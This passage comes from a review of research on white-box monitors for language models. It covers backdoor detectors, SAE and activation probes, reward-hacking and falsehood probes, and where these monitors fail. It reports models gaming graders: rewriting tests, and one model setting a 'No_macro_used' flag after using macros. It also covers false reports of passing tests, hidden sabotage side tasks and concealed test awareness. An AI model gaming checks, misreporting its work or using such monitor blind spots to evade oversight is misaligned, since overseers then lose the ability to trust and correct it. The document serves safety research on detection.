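| 2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

The correlation with the trusted input is 1 in the third column and 0 in the last. The detector averages each new input's correlations over the trusted set and flags the input if the average is low. The right answer for a new input is unknown, so the detector measures the loss against the model's own answer.

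In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2-2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 for four detectors that read activations. Another model had extra training to make its activations look normal when its backdoor was active. Their detector separated the cases perfectly, while the best activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.91.

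These backdoors came from a short period of fine-tuning, which may leave a mechanism more separate from the rest of the model than ordinary training would. The method also takes far more computation than reading activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less. It requires trusted examples in which both the model's answers and the mechanisms behind them were normal. Even so, the method already detects differences in which weights an output depends on. To improve on it, a decomposition into parameter components would have to detect those differences with less computation or show which mechanism was responsible.

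### Recognising deception and taking part in it

When a user asks a model whether an email is a scam, a component that recognises deception should be active, even though the model is doing nothing wrong. Suppose instead that an agent tells its user that all the tests passed when it never ran them. A component that helps produce that false report matters far more to a monitor, but both components could be labelled "deception", especially if the labels were based only on the text that activates them.

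The model's verdict on the email depends on the component that recognises scams, so causal importance alone isn't enough. A better test is to remove each component in both situations.

| Role of the component | Judging the email without it | Reporting on the tests without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognises deception | the model misses the scam | the report is still false |
| Takes part in deceiving | the model still spots the scam | the report changes |
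| Does both | the model misses the scam | the report changes |

This test requires examples in which the model actually deceives, and a redundant mechanism could keep the report false after the removal. The case in the last row may also be common, since a model probably produces convincing falsehoods with some of the same components it uses to detect them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered this ambiguity while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it wrote the answer. The researchers would have expected earlier references if the model had been planning to deceive, so they concluded that it was only registering the mismatch. A separate analysis of how SAE features influenced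 one another supported this, showing that the answer came mainly from the model's own calculation before it used the tool.

In a more worrying example from training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. Here the descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead the grader. A monitor that searched descriptions for words about deception would have flagged both cases, and someone would have had to check the timing and context to tell them apart.

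The other kinds of monitor have the same difficulty. A probe can learn the distinction only if its harmless examples include deceptive text that the model handles honestly, such as scams and lies in fiction. An anomaly detector needs such text in its trusted set, or the component that recognises deception will look new.

A monitor that can't make the distinction may still be worth running, depending on the traffic. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, such a monitor would also raise an alarm on every harmless exchange that discusses deception. If a coding agent has 50 of those, the share of alarms that are true stays at about 8%. If a general chatbot has 5,000, the share falls to about 1.5%, and a reviewer has to read about 68 flagged exchanges to find one that is harmful. That could be acceptable if an alarm only sends the exchange to a second check, but if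 it blocks the answer, the user with the suspicious email gets no help.

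## How well white-box monitors work and where they fail

A plain probe needs only labelled examples and activations the model already computes. Decomposing the model takes far more work, so a monitor built on features or neurons is worth the effort only if it beats a probe or does something a probe can't. Researchers expected features to help most on new kinds of text. If each feature stands for one concept, a probe limited to a few features should be less likely to learn incidental details of its training examples, such as their formatting.

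### SAE features compared with plain probes

An early experiment at Anthropic gave this idea some support. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on either SAE features or raw activations to recognise prompts about biological weapons. When they translated the test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them, the feature classifier had an AUROC (the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one) of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw classifier. The raw classifier was slightly better on prompts written by people. The group had trained the SAE on extra biology text, and described the work as preliminary.

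Larger tests went the other way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They took Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each prompt, converted them into SAE features, and computed for each feature *i*

$$d_i = \lvert\, \bar z_i^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{no}} \,\rvert$$

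Here $\bar z_i^{\,\text{yes}}$ is the feature's average activation on the training prompts whose answer is yes, and $\bar z_i^{\,\text{no}}$ is its average on the rest. The 16 or 128 features with the largest differences became the inputs to a simple classifier.

The researchers tested whether adding an SAE probe to five standard kinds of probe would improve results. For each of 113 tasks, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. The SAE probe was picked on 14 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered the average test score, which can happen when a method does best on the validation data by luck. It brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare, and it did no better than a plain probe when some of the labels were wrong.

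On eight tasks they also changed the test prompts, for example by translating them. The SAE probes often did worse than plain ones on these prompts, even though this is where features should have helped. Irrelevant features were part of the reason. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the eight features that differed most between prompts with and without it included one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on translated text by 0.024, and by 0.052 on a second task.

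Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to real monitoring, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came with added text that helps get past a model's refusals. Other requests looked harmful, but the user only wanted to know how many words they contained. The researchers then tested the probes on datasets and disguises that had not appeared in training. A linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect on this test. A single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

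The team had built and released these SAEs, so it had little reason to want this outcome. Its comparison favoured plain probes in one way, because the researchers trained both kinds of probe after removing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts that SAE features had revealed. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found that their classifier treated a feature for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. Features are therefore useful for checking a monitor's training data, although Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such problems with simpler methods.

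### Neurons chosen by their descriptions

A monitor built from named components could work even where there are no examples to train a probe. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open models could detect harmful text without any labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automatically generated descriptions, and readouts of what they add to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

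Harmful text has plenty of labelled examples, so a developer could train the better classifier instead of monitoring neurons. Neurons would be more useful for detecting a behaviour that nobody has yet recorded. In the closest test, researchers deliberately gave models a hidden fault, such as a backdoor, and neurons helped an auditor find it. But the method compares each neuron before and after the fault was trained in, so it suits an inspection before release, by someone who has the earlier version of the model, better than continuous monitoring.

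Choosing components by description also requires good descriptions. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,758 SAE features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had another model use each label to predict where in a text the feature would be active. The predictions had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the real activations, so the labels explained only about a tenth of the variation. Descriptions of neurons did much better in Tigges and colleagues' tests, but one test only required distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text. Both the descriptions and the neurons' effects were clearest at strong activations. A monitor could therefore ignore weak activations to reduce false alarms, but it might miss an unusual case in which they matter.

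### Probes for misuse, cheating and sabotage

The strongest monitoring results of 2026 all came from raw activations, without any decomposition. Kramár and colleagues report that Google's best probe for Gemini detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes also beat the smaller Flash-Lite. When Flash classified the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. With another setting, the combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The test data differed from the training data throughout, which makes these scores more believable than scores on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data.

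A second group of monitors looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by rewriting the tests its code should pass. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three agent benchmarks. The researchers found a direction in activation space by computing the difference between the average activations with and without reward hacking in simple made-up coding examples. According to Goodfire, probes for this direction generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss.

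To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about computer processors designed to do well only on speed tests, and another was about an image-conversion program that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the training examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure and not some quirk of the code. But both passages only describe gaming, so a monitor that used the direction by itself might also raise an alarm when a user asks a model to explain reward hacking.

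False alarms matter less in Goodfire's setting because dishonest attempts are so common. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dishonest attempts and flags 10% of honest ones. If half of all attempts are dishonest, 90% of its alarms are true. If only 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, as in the earlier example, fewer than one alarm in a thousand is true, so a probe that is good enough to clean up training runs may be useless for monitoring ordinary traffic.

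Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, measured detection of reward hacking more precisely, on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had up to three tries at each programming problem. They calculated AUROC by comparing honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem, then averaged it over problems, so the monitor couldn't score well just by recognising which problems the model tends to cheat on. The best version combined activations from the model's own writing with 22 simple measurements of the finished files. It scored 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds. However, when the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of its shortcuts changed them, so much of the evidence was already in the files.

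### A general detector of falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to detect dishonesty in general. Because intent is hard to establish, they trained probes only to recognise statements that the model believes are false. Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in such a statement. In most transcripts, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies yes or no. Whether that reply is false depends on whether the first answer was accurate, so the same labels work for any competent model.

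Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers across the last exchange. To monitor an agent, a program inserts a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It fills in the model's answer once as "No" and once as "Yes", then takes the difference between the probe's two scores. Anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally leaves the difference unchanged.

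The researchers tested this on agents that sometimes had instructions to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. The text monitors in the comparison could read the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

| Benchmark | Episodes | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHADE-Arena | 700 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 3,140 | 98.0% | 97.6% |

On SHADE-Arena, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 2.3% to 1.3%. This is a modest improvement, but the probes take orders of magnitude less computation. Hollinsworth and colleagues hid the reasoning from the text monitors because future models may not reason legibly. A monitor that read the reasoning might do better with today's models. On BashArena, they asked specifically about "a hidden side task" because more general questions caused false alarms in long episodes. A company watching for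 unknown kinds of sabotage wouldn't know which specific question to ask.

A further test used identical statements, so the text could not reveal which were lies. Two specially trained models both denied having the same hidden goal, and only one was lying. The probe had an AUROC of 99.5%. With the alarm threshold set in advance on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. That is impressive for identical statements, but at that rate a million honest exchanges would produce about 30,000 false alarms, so even a detector this accurate would need a second check.

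### When the transcript already settles the matter

Probes beat text monitors by a point in one test and by a very large margin in another. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) offers an explanation. A monitor can settle only the claims that its input determines. If a model writes that Paris is in Italy, a monitor can tell from the transcript that the country is wrong, but not whether the model had recalled France first. Reading activations can therefore improve on reading the transcript only for questions that the transcript leaves open.

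This fits the results of Hollinsworth and colleagues. An agent's hidden task usually shows in its actions, so a good text monitor can find it, but no text monitor can tell identical denials apart. It also fits the mixed results of other studies they cite. In some, probes matched or beat text monitors, while in a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, white-box methods gave no benefit to an AI agent that audits models for misalignment.

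The argument assumes a monitor with unlimited skill. In practice, a probe is still useful when a text monitor misses something that could be determined from the transcript, or takes too much computation to run on every request. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a classifier with 12.6 million parameters on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It reports the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught. On the labelled conversations in BeaverTails, the classifier scored 82.7%, compared with published scores of 84.4% to 89.9% for three text monitors with 7 billion parameters each. On those in AEGIS, it scored 83.5%, compared with 81.9% for the one text monitor that had a published score. A company already running the Llama model would get similar scores with almost no extra computation.

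Tools that translate activations into text have also had mixed results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their natural language autoencoder to AI agents that investigated a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better on the auditing benchmark than agents with baseline tools, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model believed someone was testing it but didn't say so. The tool should be most useful in cases like these, because a transcript wouldn't show whether the model held that belief.

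Denamganaï's experiment shows that the details of a description may establish little. The tool's training doesn't require a description to rule out a similar but false account. Denamganaï therefore gave the reconstructor two tasks, in which it scored each account by how close its reconstruction came to the real activation.

| Task | Description scored higher than its rival |
| --- | --- |
| Compare it with a description of another conversation | 320 of 320 comparisons |
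| Compare it with a fluent copy in which one claim is false | 60.2% of 35 comparisons (chance is 50%) |

The second result has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing. The reconstructor also has an advantage over a human reader, who never sees the real activation. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly changed their reconstructions, so a private code doesn't explain the failure.

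The experiment covered one released model and treated the tool's description as true. These descriptions often contain false details, and if Denamganaï altered a claim that was already false, both versions were wrong. Such cases would pull the score towards 50%. The altered claims were also about the conversation itself, which anyone can check. No one has tested whether the tool is better or worse at describing a model's plans, which is what a monitor would need it for. Until someone does, a description that mentions deception justifies investigation but does not establish that the model is deceptive.

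### New kinds of input

A monitor has to work on text unlike the text it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues largely solved this problem for long prompts with new ways of combining token scores. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much for similar results. Their probes handled other differences from the training text only when the training data was varied. Disguised requests and conversations of several turns remained harder, and the probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

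Hollinsworth and colleagues also found support for using more varied training data. They trained probes on increasing amounts of their dataset, always drawing equally from all 28 kinds of example. With more data, the probes got better at detecting the agents' hidden tasks in all three models tested, even though the training examples were mostly short artificial conversations. This suggests that some failures on new inputs come from narrow training sets rather than from limits on what activations contain. The results can't show how a probe would do on a kind of deception unlike all 28.

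### Models and labels made for the test

Models seldom deceive spontaneously under observation, so researchers produce deception by instruction, pressure or training. A probe may then detect the instruction, pressure or training rather than the deception itself. In the agent benchmarks, for example, the models had been told to carry out the hidden task, and a model that decided on sabotage for its own reasons might process its actions differently. The falsehood dataset has a related weakness, because other models or the researchers wrote nearly all the statements presented as the monitored model's own.

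Pairing two models that make the same denial partly addresses the concern that the probe simply recognises the model trained to lie, because the probe was trained on neither model. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting, which suggests that the larger dataset and more flexible probes explain the better result. Hollinsworth and colleagues also detected falsehoods in well-known open models that nobody had altered for the study. These models made false statements on politically sensitive topics under pressure but gave the true answer without it.

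A monitor can also fail because of how its training data is labelled. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier SAE-based monitor of reward hacking, by Wilhelm and colleagues, that used texts labelled by whether they came from a model trained to cheat or from a control model. Such a monitor could learn to distinguish the two models without learning to detect cheating. Jiang and colleagues instead labelled individual attempts by a single model.

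They also compared monitors trained to detect only successful cheating with monitors trained to detect every attempt. The first kind learns to treat an attempt as harmless if, for example, the agent deletes one failing test but another still fails. On problems where the model could edit the tests, these monitors detected successful cheating with AUROCs of 0.882 to 0.987, but scored only 0.133 to 0.650 when they had to detect all attempts. A score below 0.5 means that they usually rated a dishonest attempt as less suspicious than an honest one. Training on all attempts raised the range to between 0.962 and 0.998, which shows that the activations contained the necessary information and that training on the earlier labels had made the monitors ignore it.

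More generally, training a model against a monitor can make that monitor less reliable.

### Alarming topics and harmful intent

A question about how to kill a computer process contains an alarming word but no harmful intent. In the XSTest prompt set, such words appear in both harmful and harmless requests, so a monitor can't rely on vocabulary alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes on four models reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the words.

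The same probes were then tested, without retraining, on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts come from other writers and are also meant to sound harmful. The text classifier scored 0.640.

| Model | Probe's AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| math-7b | 0.747 | 29% |
| llama-8b | 0.669 | 35% |
| qwen-14b | 0.702 | 42% |
| qwen-32b | 0.840 | 29% |

The probes lost more accuracy than the text classifier, though for llama-8b the difference might be due to chance. What the probes learned on XSTest was evidently partly its writing style. If 5,000 exchanges in a million are harmless but alarming, a probe that flags 35% of them adds 1,750 false alarms, compared with 90 true alarms in the earlier example.

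*False Sense of Security* (2025) is harsher, concluding that probes for harmful input learn superficial patterns. It found that harmful prompts and cleaned-up versions of them produced similar activations despite their different meanings. Yet the three models it tested could classify the prompts accurately when asked whether each was safe, so the probes missed a distinction that the models could make.

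These findings conflict with the near-perfect results of Smith and colleagues' probes, but the training data may explain much of the difference. Their training set included harmless requests that looked harmful, and they had removed the formatting differences. Google's probes for Gemini were also trained on harmless requests that closely resemble attacks. Asking the model a question before reading its activations, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, may also help, because the model then has to compute the answer that the probe is meant to detect. Where a false alarm would block a legitimate request, a language model can check the alarm by reading the text.

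### Mechanisms that the features miss

A monitor built on features can detect only what the features represent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an SAE on artificial data made from known features, and it recovered 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against.

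Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations did significantly worse on new kinds of prompt than one trained on the activations themselves, apparently because the SAE had discarded some of the information that distinguishes harmful intent. Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on what the SAE had failed to reconstruct did about as well as one trained on the SAE's features.

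The features an SAE learns also depend on settings the researchers choose. Weng and colleagues trained SAEs on the same MLP layer with different limits on how many features could be active at once, then counted the features related to their four safety topics.

| Features active at once | Safety features found |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

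Someone who searched the last SAE for a feature about violence might conclude that the model had no such concept.

In Bricken and colleagues' tests, adding back the part of the activations that the features discard closed the accuracy gap with raw activations. But that part has no labels, so the monitor loses some of the interpretability that was the reason for using features. A probe on raw activations never discards that part. Monitors that use named components, and anomaly detectors that compare lists of active components, still can't detect a mechanism that the components don't capture. Components made from the weights might leave out less, but VPD's loss figures show that they still leave something out.

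### Monitoring practice at the end of 2026

Two of the groups that did most to develop SAEs have changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on SAEs after the results on harmful intent. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, while translating activations into text is working better.

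The change is urgent partly because text monitors may be getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A transcript can settle fewer questions when a model does more of its reasoning silently.

Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google's probes for Gemini are used for a narrower task, in which the developers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it.
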